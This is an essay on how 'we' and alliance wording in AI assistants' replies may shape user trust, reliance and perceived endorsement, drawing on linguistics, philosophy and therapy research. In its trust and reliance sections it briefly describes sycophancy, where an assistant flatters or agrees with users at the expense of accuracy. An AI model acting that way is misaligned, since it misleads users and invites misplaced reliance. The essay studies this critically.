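# "We" and Alliance Language in AI Assistants' Replies and Their Effect on User Trust

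## The meanings of "we" and how trust is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which generate text after training on enormous amounts of human writing. Their replies often present the work as shared. A reply about a household budget might open with "let's go through our numbers", and a reply about a divorce might close with "we'll get through this together". *Alliance language* is wording that presents speaker and listener as partners with a common aim, whether or not it includes the word "we". Software used such wording before language models existed. Installation programs of the 1990s displayed lines like "We're almost done!" while they copied files.

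People now bring medical, legal and financial questions to AI assistants, and they may give more weight to advice from a partner than from a tool. An assistant that says "we" might therefore lead users to depend on it more than its accuracy warrants. Users might also read "our plan" as a sign that the assistant approves of the plan, when it has only offered to format it. Few experiments have changed only the pronoun in a language model's reply and then observed what users do. Most of the evidence comes from other settings, including political speech, therapy and older scripted chatbots. Because "we" and "trust" each have several meanings, this evidence applies to AI assistants only if the researchers studied the same kind of "we" and measured the same kind of trust.

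### Five uses in one reply

Take an invented case. A pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website. A customer who is still learning English has missed a blood-pressure tablet, feels bad about it, and wants help with a note to the doctor. The assistant replies:

> Have we taken our pills today? It's okay if not. We all forget sometimes. Your note says "eat a pill", but in English we say "take a pill". Let's plan the week so we don't miss another. Also, we have updated our delivery terms.

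"Let's plan the week" is a plain example of *inclusive* "we", which covers both speaker and listener. The speaker is proposing that the customer and the assistant plan the week together.

The "we" in "We have updated our delivery terms" is *exclusive*, meaning that it covers the speaker and others but leaves out the listener, in this case the customer. It may not include the assistant either, since a human clerk belongs to the company but the program only relays its announcements. This company "we" can earn goodwill without implying a partnership with the user. *Chatbots language design* (2021) studied chatbots for tourist information, where "I" could only mean the bot, while "we" could stand for the visitor centre's staff or for tourist advisers in general. Participants preferred "we", and the study suggests this is because it makes the bot more credible by placing it among people who know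 the area. The finding concerns which answers people liked in one narrow field, and it doesn't show that they trusted or followed those answers more.

In "We all have moments like that", "we" means all humans. The line is modeled on a reply from the chatbot Pi, which began "We all have moments" and described regretting one's words as "part of being human". *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes that reply among its examples of wording that leads people to attribute human qualities to software. Assistants also write this way about biology. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 explaining the human taste for sugar with "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology". This use of "we" is grammatically inclusive because it includes the listener,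 but it doesn't propose any joint work. In the customer's case, the assistant offers the consolation that other people forget things too, but wrongly counts itself among them.

The grammar tip also comes almost word for word from a real exchange. Alexandra Urakova asked ChatGPT for a small correction and got back "In English, we say it this way." In *When AI Says 'We'*, Urakova takes the pronoun as a claim to belong to the community of English speakers, and hears in it the authority of a teacher correcting a learner. The sentence leaves unclear whether the learner is part of this "we", and someone who has just made a mistake may well feel shut out. Urakova's essay is one reader's reaction, so it shows that the reaction happens but not how often.

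"We" can also mean the listener alone, as when an assistant asks, "Have we taken our pills today?" Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Bernauer (2022), in *Who is we?*, give the doctor's version, "How are we feeling today?", as a recognised special use. Pennebaker, Slatcher and Chung (2005), in *Linguistic Markers of Psychological State through Media Interviews*, give a household example, "We need to take out the trash", said by someone who doesn't intend to do it. They treat this "we" as a way for the speaker to keep a distance from the task, which is close to the opposite of partnership.

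The remaining "we" is in "so we don't miss another". The planning was nominally joint, but only the customer can miss a dose. Most readers will not notice that the meaning changes within a few words, because the second "we" seems to refer to the pair that "let's" has just introduced. Real replies probably make this shift often, and any classification of the uses has to allow for cases that fall between two kinds.

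### Languages that make the writer choose

English leaves all this to context. Cysouw, in *Inclusive/Exclusive Distinction in Independent Pronouns*, explains that an inclusive pronoun must refer to the person addressed, with others optional, that an exclusive pronoun leaves that person out, and that a speaker of English has to translate both as "we". Plenty of languages are stricter. APiCS's *Inclusive/exclusive distinction in independent personal pronouns* reproduces Cysouw's counts for 200 languages: 63 have separate forms and 120, the group English resembles, use one form for both. (The other 17 fit neither description.)

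Indonesian is one of the languages that separate these meanings, with *kita* for "we, including you" and *kami* for "we, but not you". The pharmacy's notice about its terms needs *kami*, and the proposal to plan the week needs *kita*. An assistant writing formal Indonesian therefore has to choose, where an English reply can stay vague. If a customer reports a failed payment and the English reply is "we can fix this", the customer has to guess whether they need to do something, and may guess wrong. In Indonesian, they would know from *kita* that they have something to do, or from *kami* that they can wait for the company. But casual speakers around Jakarta use *kita* for nearly every "we", so a chatty reply can be as ambiguous as the English one.

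Indonesian also allows a cleaner experiment than English does. A researcher could show Indonesian readers two replies that differ only in the word for "we", using *kita* (which includes the reader) in one and *kami* (which excludes the reader) in the other, in sentences where both make sense. The word itself would settle whether the reader is included, whereas an experiment in English has to rely on readers to infer it. The comparison would still not isolate warmth, because changing the word also changes who seems to be doing the work.

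Unlike "we", the English "let's" nearly always includes the listener. A prisoner asking to be released says "let us go", never "let's go". But when a nurse tells a patient "let's take our tablets", only the patient takes them.

Replies can also express alliance without a plural pronoun. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to generative AI for emotional support, describes replies that called users "mate", "brother" or "star". When one participant asked for a more conversational tone, the reply included a direct offer of alliance: "Think of me as a friend".

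### Why counting the word is not enough

An easy way to study pronouns in large amounts of text is to count them. A widely used program for this is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which Pennebaker helped create. The version from the early 2000s searched for more than 2,000 words and word stems, sorted them into 74 categories, and reported each category as a percentage of the text. LIWC puts "we", "us" and "our" in the same category, regardless of whom they refer to.

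Pennebaker and colleagues used LIWC to analyze media interviews with three American presidential hopefuls and found nearly identical rates of "we" words: 1.88% for John Kerry, 1.96% for John Edwards and 2.01% for Al Gore. They could not say what this meant, because LIWC could not distinguish a "we" that expresses a bond from the "royal" kind that expresses distance. The same person can use both. As mayor of New York, Rudolph Giuliani used "we" at a very high rate in his early years in office, along with many angry words and few uses of "I". After the attacks of September 2001, he used more of the personal "we". A raw count of "we" counts both kinds together. LIWC's *How It Works* acknowledges that the program is "a relatively crude instrument".

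Counting uses of "we" doesn't show whom the word refers to, and Rehbein and colleagues tested how well the word form alone predicts this in German parliamentary speeches. Two of them assigned 1,163 first-person plural pronouns by hand to one of nine referents, such as the country, the government, the parliament or the speaker's party. They agreed well, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they instead guessed the most common referent for each word form, they were right 36.6% of the time. The lower-case form *wir* appeared 600 times and was used for all nine referents. Its most common referent, the parliament, accounted for only 185 of those uses.

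They also describe two earlier studies. Jukka Tyrkkö tracked pronouns across two centuries of political speeches and treated every "we" as inclusive. Isabel Íñigo-Mora sorted the "we" of British parliamentary question sessions by hand and found that 14.5% were inclusive and 53.4% exclusive. Her study shows that assuming every "we" is inclusive can be far off, though it does not refute Tyrkkö's, because question sessions are not speeches.

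Sorting uses of "we" requires reading the sentence, and language models can now do some of that reading. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of undesirable social behaviour in chatbots, and one of its rules forbids a "we" that implies the assistant is human. The instructions for the AI model that judges the replies distinguish that "we" from the collaborative "we" and "let's", which the rule permits. On a sample of 20 replies, two human annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time, and the main AI judge agreed with the annotators in 87.5% of comparisons. The sample is small, and a yes-or-no question is easier than choosing among nine referents, but an error rate of about one in eight is still far better than guessing by word form.

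*Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?* (2026), an unsigned web essay, shows how counting "we" can give a different result from reading it in context. The essay collected 2,200 replies from 11 models to questions about topics such as dreams, jealousy and nostalgia, and used a filter to flag every reply containing "we", "us", "our", "ours" or "ourselves". One person then read the flagged replies to see which really placed the model among humans, so the exact results depend on that person's judgment. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the false-positive rate was 28.8%, often because of sentences like "We don't know why". That "we" arguably speaks for science, or for informed people generally, much like the "we" in "in English, we say". A study of claims to expertise would therefore count it, even though it is a false positive in a study of claims to be human.

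So measuring alliance language only by the rate of "we" in assistants' replies would wrongly include the delivery terms and miss the "mate".

### Trust, reliance, calibration and perceived endorsement

The different meanings of "trust" also need to be separated. If the pharmacy's assistant then tells the customer to take the missed tablet now, a researcher could ask several different questions about what happens next.

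*Trust*, in the narrow sense, is an attitude, the customer's belief that the assistant can be depended on. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, for instance by having customers rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree with "I can depend on this assistant". *Reliance* is behaviour. To measure it, an experimenter can have people answer a question, show them the assistant's advice, let them answer again, and count how often they switch to the advice when it differs from their first answer.

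What people think of a chatbot doesn't always match how they act on its advice. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a chatbot for menstrual health, participants often checked its answers on Google before accepting them, and this early checking often led to trust later. One participant consulted her sister before passing the chatbot's recommendation to a friend. Another chose a medicine she already knew. These are anecdotes from a few users, not measurements, but they show how a person can think well of a chatbot and still not act on its word alone. People probably also often follow advice they don't much trust, as a tired parent might at midnight when checking would take an hour.

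Whether either quantity is good or bad depends on how reliable the assistant is. *Calibrated trust* is high where the assistant is reliable and low where it is not. To measure it, researchers ask users how likely the assistant is to be right on each of several topics, then compare those estimates with how often it is right. A user who says 80% for drug interactions and 50% for shop opening hours is well calibrated if those are the true rates. If friendlier wording adds ten points to both estimates, the user's trust rises but their calibration gets worse. The same wording would improve calibration for a user whose estimates started out ten points too low on both topics. DeVrio and colleagues summarise earlier work warning that humanlike technology can attract misplaced trust and lead people to rely on it where it does not merit their confidence. A trust questionnaire alone can't show that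 trust is misplaced, because it doesn't measure calibration.

*Perceived endorsement*, a separate concept, is the user's belief that the assistant agrees with or approves of a claim, plan or act. Suppose the customer is thinking of stopping the tablets altogether. One reply begins "Let's look at our plan to stop the tablets" and another begins "Here is a look at your plan to stop the tablets", but the rest is identical. Neither opening contains any approval of stopping. The researcher shows each version to a different group and asks, "Does the assistant think stopping is a good idea?" If more people say yes after "our plan", the wording has led users to perceive an endorsement that isn't in the reply's content.

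Perceived endorsement differs from *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic reply endorses the bad plan, but users can perceive endorsement even in a reply that later advises against the plan. Perceived endorsement also differs from trust, because a customer may be sure that the assistant approves and not care, or may trust it a great deal and understand that it disapproves.

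### When more reliance helps

If alliance language makes people follow an assistant's advice more often, they are better off only when the assistant is more likely to be right than they are.

The assistant is right with probability *q*. The user, working alone, is right with probability *u*, independently of whether the assistant is right. Friendlier wording raises the probability that the user follows the advice by *d*, whether the advice is right or wrong. A user who does not follow the advice keeps their own answer.

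The extra following helps when the advice is right and the user would have been wrong, which adds *dq*(1 − *u*) to the user's accuracy. It hurts when the advice is wrong and the user would have been right, which takes away *d*(1 − *q*)*u*. Subtract the loss from the gain, and the *qu* terms cancel:

change in accuracy = *d*(*q* − *u*)

Let *d* be 0.15 and *u* be 0.6. Over 1,000 questions the arithmetic runs as follows.

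| Per 1,000 questions | Assistant right 80% of the time | Assistant right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra times the user follows right advice | 120 | 75 |
| Answers gained (user alone would have been wrong) | 48 | 30 |
| Extra times the user follows wrong advice | 30 | 75 |
| Answers lost (user alone would have been right) | 18 | 45 |
| Net change | +30 | −15 |

Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points with the good assistant and falls by 1.5 with the poor one, but the user is no better at telling good advice from bad with either. If they used to follow right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time, they now follow them 85% and 65% of the time, and the gap is still 20 points. An experiment that pairs friendly wording with a good assistant could easily report that the wording improved people's decisions, when it only made them more likely to follow the assistant's advice,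 whether or not it was right.

The user's own skill matters just as much. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time alone would lose 1.5 percentage points of accuracy by relying more on the same assistant that helped the customer, which is right 80% of the time.

The assumptions are strong. Independence fails when a popular myth misleads both the user and the assistant, and it fails completely when a sycophantic assistant repeats whatever the user already believes. Following the advice then changes none of the user's answers and can affect only their confidence. Using the formula also means assuming that friendly wording doesn't make people less careful with their own answers, and that the users it persuades are as likely to be wrong as other users.

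The assumption of an equal rise for right and wrong advice is perhaps the most doubtful one, and the most interesting to relax. With the 50% assistant, a 15-point rise in following right advice is a net benefit as long as the rise for wrong advice stays below 10 points. Some alliance language might keep it below that level. For example, "Let's check this against the label" is as friendly as "let's go with this", but it also prompts the customer to check the advice.

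Finally, the sum gives every answer equal weight. With the good assistant, the user gained 48 answers and lost 18. If each lost answer does three times as much harm as each gained answer does good, the net gain becomes a net loss. This could plausibly happen at a pharmacy, where the gained answers might be about how to store tablets and the lost ones might lead to double doses.

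## Why "we" can sound like agreement

A user tells an assistant that they mean to put all their savings into a café, and asks for help with the money side. The reply might open in any of these ways:

- "Let's draw up the opening budget."
- "Our plan is solid."
- "Here is a budget for your plan; I think the risk is too high."

An assistant uses some of these words to state a view of the plan, others to presuppose something (take it for granted without stating it), and the rest only to offer help.

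| Words | What they do |
|---|---|
| "solid" | Assert approval |
| "the risk is too high" | Assert disapproval |
| "our plan" | Presuppose a plan that user and assistant share |
| "the opening budget" | Presuppose that the café will open |
| "your plan" | Presuppose only that the user has a plan |
| "let's draw up", "here is a budget" | Offer help |

Linguists have a rough test for telling assertion from presupposition, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, mentions: what a sentence presupposes usually survives when someone negates the sentence. "Our plan is not solid" withdraws the approval, but the plan is still "ours". An assistant can therefore write as a partner and call the plan a bad one in the same breath. Users may not keep the two apart so neatly, and the argument that they don't goes roughly like this:

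1. "Our plan" presupposes a plan that the user and the assistant both accept.
2. If nobody objects, the conversation goes on as though both accept it.
3. Anyone who accepts a plan approves of it.
4. So a user who reads "our plan" and lets it pass will conclude that the assistant approves.

The theories relevant to these steps are about people talking or writing to other people. Applying them to assistants is a guess, so for each theory it helps to ask what result would show the guess was wrong.

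### Politeness and approval

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) explain polite wording by "face", the public image that people want others to respect. It includes the wish to act without interference (*negative face*) and the wish for approval (*positive face*). *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* restates their definition of positive face as the wish that other people want for you what you want for yourself. A request interferes with someone, so speakers soften it. One of the fifteen friendly strategies that Brown and Levinson list is to include both speaker and hearer in the activity, as in "Let's get on with dinner, eh?"

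*Using "We" Language*, a passage in a Macmillan communication textbook, gives an everyday example from its writer's training as a yoga instructor. The writer learned to replace "I want you to step forward left" with "Let's step forward with our left legs". Students said they liked the more personal style, although the new wording was still an instruction.

"Let's draw up the opening budget" is a request too, since the user has to find out the rent and get quotes from suppliers. If Brown and Levinson's account carries over to assistants, "let's" should help most when the request is unwelcome. A researcher could show café owners either "Let's cut the kitchen budget by a third" or "Cut the kitchen budget by a third" and ask how pushy it sounds. If both sound equally pushy, the account doesn't hold for assistants.

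The definition of positive face links "we" more closely to approval. The user wants to open the café, and positive face is the wish that others want this for them too. If a friendly "we" pleases the user by satisfying that wish, it also hints that the assistant wants the café to open. But Brown and Levinson separate cooperation from shared values, and people do often cooperate with colleagues whose values they don't share. They class joint activity as a way to convey cooperation, and they put presupposing that the hearer shares your values under a different strategy, claiming common ground.

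But readers may not sort phrases the way theorists do. Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, make this objection to research in this tradition, arguing that analysts should study how the people involved negotiate what is polite rather than predict it. Some café owners may well find "let's" cloying when it comes from software. An experimenter who labels a reply "friendly" needs to ask users whether they agree.

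The linguist Ken Hyland, who studies academic prose, describes a different use of "we", in which academic writers draw readers into a conclusion as though writer and reader had worked it out together. An assistant might write, "Adding rent to wages, we see that the café breaks even in month eight", when the user has added nothing. Here the user comes to agree with the assistant, whereas in perceived endorsement the assistant seems to agree with the user. Researchers could test this effect by showing users a wrong total, introduced by "we see that" for half of them and "this gives" for the other half. If both groups catch the error equally often, the pronoun isn't drawing users into the conclusion.

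### Who stands behind the words

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the ordinary notion of a "speaker", which he thought too crude, into roles. The *animator* produces the words, the *author* chooses them, and the *principal* is the person whose position they establish and who is committed to them. One person usually fills all the roles, but someone who reads a deposition aloud only animates it. An interpreter at a political speech voices words that commit the politician, although a speechwriter may have written them. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies the scheme to a story Ann tells about her husband, Don. When Ann repeats Don's remark, she voices it but holds him accountable for it.

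"We" complicates the role of principal. Goffman points out that a principal speaks in some capacity, perhaps as an office holder or a member of a group, and that people speaking in such a capacity often say "we". The same person can switch capacity during a committee meeting, which people call "changing hats".

A speaker can say "we" without agreeing with what they say. When a defence lawyer tells the court "we were nowhere near the warehouse", the lawyer chose the words, but they state the client's position. A juror who took the "we" as proof that the lawyer privately believes the alibi would be mistaken. The "we" signals that the lawyer represents the client, which doesn't require the lawyer to agree.

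The assistant composes and produces the sentence "Our plan is solid", but it is unclear who the principal is, meaning the party whose position the sentence expresses. It might be the user, if the assistant is speaking for the user's venture as a lawyer would. (Goffman notes that parents use "we" this way when they speak for small children rather than to them.) It might also be the assistant as adviser, or the company that runs the assistant, though the company would probably deny having an opinion about the plan. "I think your plan is solid" is much less ambiguous.

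If Goffman is right, users who read "our plan is solid" should disagree about who is vouching for the plan, while users who read "I think your plan is solid" should mostly name the assistant. If they name the assistant just as often after "our", the pronoun hasn't made it less clear who is vouching. On Goffman's account, "we" might make an endorsement weaker than "I" would, whereas the usual worry is that "we" makes it stronger.

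The comparison with a lawyer is limited, because people in a courtroom know which capacity the lawyer is speaking in, while users of a chat window may not know this about the assistant. The same assistant may act as accountant, friend and typist in one afternoon. Goffman adds that when speakers choose a capacity for themselves, they also partly choose one for their listeners. If the assistant sounds like a co-founder, it puts the user in the position of a co-founder too, and co-founders normally believe in the business.

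An assistant can also use these roles to avoid taking a position. The Open University describes how television interviewers, who must not seem biased, ask pointed questions by shifting between speaking for themselves and voicing somebody else's words. Similarly, an assistant that says "A bank would call this too risky" gives the user a warning without showing whether it agrees.

### What "our plan" takes for granted

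The first two steps of the argument rest on the idea of common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she'll be in town tomorrow and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about the visit, but it would be common ground between them only if she had written to them jointly, so that each could see that the other knew. For Stalnaker, something is common ground when everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on.

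New material can enter the common ground without anyone stating it. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this *accommodation*. If a remark needs a presupposition that isn't there yet, making the remark adds it, within limits, as long as nobody objects. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't change the count to four.

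Lewis extends the rule to plans. Two people are plotting to steal plutonium, and one says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." Nobody had mentioned a car, but the remark makes sense only if there is one, so a car may now be part of the plan. The other plotter can keep it out, at least for a while, by asking whether mopeds would be better.

"The opening budget" works like "the getaway car". If the user had only meant to look into running a café, the phrase makes the opening part of the plan unless they say otherwise. "Our" makes the plan joint in the same way. The user could reply that it is *their* plan, but that would be pedantic, and letting it pass takes no effort. The first two steps of the argument look fairly secure.

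It is less clear whether users would also accept implied approval without noticing it, and Stalnaker's examples can support either answer. Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he accepts it at once because people can be presumed to know whether they have sisters. An assistant would seem to know its own attitude, so a user might accept just as readily that it supports their plan. But the assistant can't be presumed to know whether a café that hasn't opened will make a profit, so the user has less reason to accept that implication.

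On the other hand, Stalnaker thinks that noteworthy news may be out of place when it is conveyed as background information. In his example, taken from the linguist Kai von Fintel, a father doesn't know that his daughter is engaged until she tells him she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. Approval of someone staking all their savings is also noteworthy, so a careful user might expect the assistant to state it outright and read nothing into "our". But the father still learns of the engagement, and a user might likewise infer approval from "our".

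The inference from accepting a plan to approving of it is the weak step. Lewis's plotters might plan to steal the plutonium only to show that the plant needs better security, while taking for granted that they won't steal it. Stalnaker's notion of acceptance also requires little commitment, since people accept things for the sake of argument, to plan for a contingency, or because a correction would be a distraction. Bob may leave "the man drinking a martini" uncorrected, although he knows the glass holds Perrier, if the drink doesn't matter. An assistant that draws up an opening budget has accepted the opening in this sense, just as an accountant does when preparing accounts for a business they wouldn't invest in.

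The argument fails as logic, but it could still describe what users do. The plotters know they are running a security exercise, and Bob knows about the Perrier, but the café owner has no such clue to what kind of acceptance this is and has to guess. Simons (2003), in *Presupposition and Accommodation*, argues that, given Stalnaker's own views, interests drive accommodation, rather than the requirements of the sentence. Extending that to wishful thinking is speculative, but someone about to spend their savings has an obvious interest in finding that the assistant is on their side.

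An experiment could separate the effect of accommodation from that of warmth by comparing three phrasings. "Let's draw up the opening budget" and "Here is the opening budget" equally presuppose the opening, while "Here is a budget in case you decide to open" does not. If accommodation produces perceived endorsement, the first two should produce about the same amount, and both should produce more than the third. If the "let's" version scores clearly higher than "Here is the opening budget", something else contributes, most likely warmth.

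A warning should also undo the effect, since accommodation happens only if nobody objects to the presupposition. Lewis argues that once someone raises a possibility the others had been ignoring, it is hard to ignore again. "You could lose all of it" should therefore keep its force even if "our plan" comes later in the reply. If users who have read and remembered the warning still say the assistant approves of the plan, accommodation can't be the explanation.

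Open approval is different because the user can later show that it was wrong. *Scorekeeping* (2018) treats an assertion as both a proposal to add information to the common ground and a commitment by the speaker. If the assistant calls a plan for a café "solid" and the café fails, the user can quote that word and complain. They have much less to point to if the assistant only said "Let's draw up the opening budget."

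### Phrases that listeners discount

All this assumes that users take the words literally, and people often don't do that with conventional phrases. Doctors and restaurant servers both use a "we" that means only the person they're addressing, and Language Log's *Hyper-inclusive Speaker-exclusive we* finds that dictionaries already record this use. Diners who hear "how are we doing?" understand that the waiter is asking only about them. If "let's" has become as routine in assistants' replies, users won't hear it as requiring a shared plan, so they won't need to accommodate one.

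People should discount this kind of language more as they get used to it. Daily users should read less approval into "let's" than new users do, and both groups should discount "let's" more than "our plan", which is probably less of a set phrase. If daily users see as much approval in "let's" as new users do, familiarity may not be making them discount it. But people who like being agreed with may also use assistants most, which could hide an effect of familiarity.

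### Whether an assistant can be a party to "we"

In *Walking Together*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990) gives "we" a stronger meaning than the other theorists do. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack drifts ahead, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. She wouldn't be entitled to do so merely because each wanted to walk beside the other and both knew it. The entitlement arises when each openly expresses willingness to join the other in accepting the goal, and both know that this has happened, as when Jack asks if he may join her and Sue says that would be nice. They then form what Gilbert calls a *plural subject*, which "we" refers to, and neither can cancel their commitment alone. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, still holds that each party needs the others' agreement to leave early.

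Jansen (2018), in *We are no Plural Subject*, argues that the intimacy Gilbert hears in "we" comes from something other than joint commitment. If so, an assistant's "we" could feel intimate without implying that the assistant and the user have any obligation to each other.

The user asked for help and the assistant answered "Let's draw up the opening budget", which looks a lot like the exchange between Jack and Sue. If Gilbert is right, the two now seem to share a commitment, but only to drawing up the budget. It doesn't extend to opening the café or to thinking that opening it is wise, just as Sue can walk with Jack and find the route dull.

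"Our plan is solid" goes further, because Gilbert thinks that people can also hold views jointly. Suppose Jack remarks on the terrific weather and Sue agrees. When a friend complains of the heat, Sue can answer, "We think it's great." From then on, both must try to appear to be of one mind. Similarly, if the user agrees that the plan is solid and the assistant calls it reckless the next day, the assistant has gone back on a shared view. Users who read "our plan is solid" should then feel more entitled to complain than users who read "the plan is solid", but only if they had agreed, since Gilbert requires both sides to express readiness to commit. If the two groups feel equally let down, the users did not take "our" as a commitment.

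Gilbert's 1990 text suggests that an assistant can't keep its side of an agreement, since it defines a social group as a set of human beings who form a plural subject. The definition was about human society and may not have been meant to settle whether machines qualify, but the mechanism is also hard to apply to them. Each party offers their will to a common pool, and it is doubtful that a program has a will to offer. If the assistant also keeps no record once the chat ends, the user can no longer hold it to the budget.

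The case for saying yes starts from Gilbert's later wording, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Joint Commitment* reports as a condition on "two or more agents", who express readiness to pursue a goal "as a body" and know that they have all done so. An assistant can write that it is ready, keep at the task, and put the wages back in when the user complains that it left them out, which is roughly what Jack should do when Sue calls after him. It may not matter if the assistant has no conscience, because Gilbert argues that the obligations of a shared walk aren't moral ones. She finds it implausible that people without any concept of moral duty couldn't go for a walk together.

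The better argument for "no" is that, on Gilbert's account, both sides have obligations. The user would then need the assistant's agreement to stop planning the café halfway through the budget, and hardly anyone would think that. If the user can leave at any time and the assistant has to carry on, the arrangement is a service, even if the assistant often writes "we". This argument holds regardless of what goes on inside the machine.

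Users can believe in a joint commitment that doesn't exist, though, and that belief is enough to affect how they read "our plan". A researcher could ask people who abandoned a project midway whether they felt they ought to tell the assistant. If many did, and more did when the assistant had written "our plan" than when it had written "your plan", they were treating the pronoun much as Gilbert describes.

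## Transcripts of therapists, doctors and carers

Researchers have recorded many therapists, doctors and spouses saying "we" when they talk with, or about, the people they help. These are people talking to people, so the recordings bear on an assistant's "we" only by analogy. But some of the listeners filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and researchers followed the health of others for months. Psychotherapy has been studied most, because therapists since Freud have thought that their relationship with the patient is part of what makes treatment effective.

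### What therapists mean by an alliance

The usual definition of an alliance comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin's *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979). It describes an alliance between someone who seeks change and someone who offers to help bring it about, and divides it into goals, tasks and a bond. For example, a patient who avoids trains because of panic attacks might agree with their therapist on the goal of commuting again, and on tasks such as keeping a diary of the attacks and riding the train for one stop. The bond is the trust and attachment between them, and how much they need depends on the task. Keeping a diary probably takes less trust than talking about a memory the patient has never shared with anyone.

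Bordin thought the idea would also fit teachers and students. In a footnote, he extends it to prisons, where staff and inmates typically settle on an alliance to get through their time together with as little upset as possible. Wampold and Flückiger still define the alliance by the same three elements in *The alliance in mental health care* (2023).

A therapist and patient can agree on goals and tasks without the therapist approving of the patient's beliefs. Bordin writes that psychoanalytic treatment rests on their agreement that the patient's troubles come, to a significant extent, from the patient's own ways of thinking, feeling and acting. A patient who accepts this has agreed to let the therapist question those ways. So the alliance can be strong even when the therapist thinks the patient is wrong about a great deal, and a high alliance score is not evidence that the patient thinks the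 therapist endorses their beliefs.

Another psychotherapy researcher, Lester Luborsky, described the alliance as developing in two phases. In the first, *Type I*, the patient sees a warm and supportive therapist as a powerful source of help. In the second, *Type II*, the patient has faith in the process itself and shares ownership of it, with a sense of working together. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an exchange that seems stuck between the two. The client says the therapist is the expert and so can show the way. The therapist answers that "we need a common understanding", and the client asks, "Well, aren't you going to tell me what I should do?" The therapist has said "we", but the client still wants instructions. An assistant can likewise write "let's work this out together" to someone who only wants the answer.

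Researchers usually measure the alliance by questionnaire, most often a version of the Working Alliance Inventory. The short form has 12 statements, which patients rate on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always", with separate scores for goals, tasks and bond. The statements cover, for example, whether patient and therapist agree on what the patient should work on, whether they respect each other, and whether the therapist is sincerely concerned for the patient's welfare. There is also a version for therapists. Other questionnaires address the partnership more directly, and one has an item on whether patient and therapist felt joined in a struggle against the patient's problems. The main questionnaires share less than half of their variance, so they don't all measure quite the same thing.

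Flückiger and colleagues caution that the alliance emerges over a whole course of interaction, so researchers cannot code any single response as "the alliance". A count of "we" can therefore show at most whether the word tends to accompany a good alliance.

A therapist can also say "we" too early. In a transcript in *Alliance in Individual Psychotherapy*, by Horvath, Del Re and colleagues, a therapist justifies a question by saying "we agreed" that past relationships were worth looking at. The client cuts in with "Yes, unfinished business . . . and all that." After a pause, the therapist takes the claim back and says the client may not be convinced. The client had accommodated the therapist, in Lewis's sense, by letting "we agreed" pass without agreeing, and the therapist noticed only because the tone was off. Horvath and colleagues think that stepping back in this way builds the alliance.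 An assistant has less tone to go on, since "sure, sounds good" looks much the same in writing whether or not the user means it.

### Whether a good alliance makes people better

Patients who report a better alliance tend to do better in therapy. Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 independent samples, with more than 30,000 patients, and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Alliance is therefore associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes (the square of the correlation). The correlation was lower for alliance rated in the first five sessions (0.22) than in the last three (0.30). *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) accordingly puts the share for early alliance at 5%. In 23 samples of people who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation was 0.275, so the link doesn't seem to depend on meeting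 in person.

Researchers still disagree about whether a good alliance causes improvement or results from it. *The D\*Phase-study*, the plan for a trial of depression treatments, gives the sceptical view that early improvement may produce a good alliance, since people who already feel better have reason to think well of their therapist. Flückiger and colleagues tested a version of this view in 66 studies by comparing the plain correlation between alliance and outcome with one adjusted for factors such as the patient's condition at the start and early progress. The correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that was not statistically significant. They call the alliance a moderate causal factor in the sense used in longitudinal research, meaning that it comes first and predicts what follows. They also say that this isn't experimental proof, because nobody can ethically assign patients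 to a bad alliance.

Studies that track the order of events more closely disagree. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that alliance predicted improvement in nine studies that used regression, but that the recent studies that measured alliance and symptoms most frequently found no influence on symptoms. Some of the others traced the whole effect to patients who did more of their exposure exercises, in which they face what they fear. The alliance would then help by getting patients to do the exercises. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* followed 98 depressed patients and found no link between a relationship scale and symptom change either before or after week 5. But with so few patients, its estimate for earlier change ranged from −0.15 to 0.43, so a link of the usual size is still possible.

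The best guess is perhaps that the link between alliance and symptoms runs both ways. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes a meta-analysis of individual patients' records in which better alliance and milder symptoms were linked in both directions within the same patient over the first seven sessions. But an exploratory analysis of 86 people in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* found that alliance predicted later symptoms but not the reverse.

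An alliance may not depend on the word "we", since a therapist might build one by listening well and rarely say it. *Linguistic features of the therapeutic alliance in the first session* (Negri, Christian and colleagues, 2019) analysed 40 first sessions at an Italian hospital. Patients who had described their experiences with feeling and reflected on them by the middle of the session had higher alliance ratings by its end. Buchholz's *Doing We* covers far more than the word "we", and looks for the alliance in patients' stories, in hesitations and in the new metaphors that a conversation creates.

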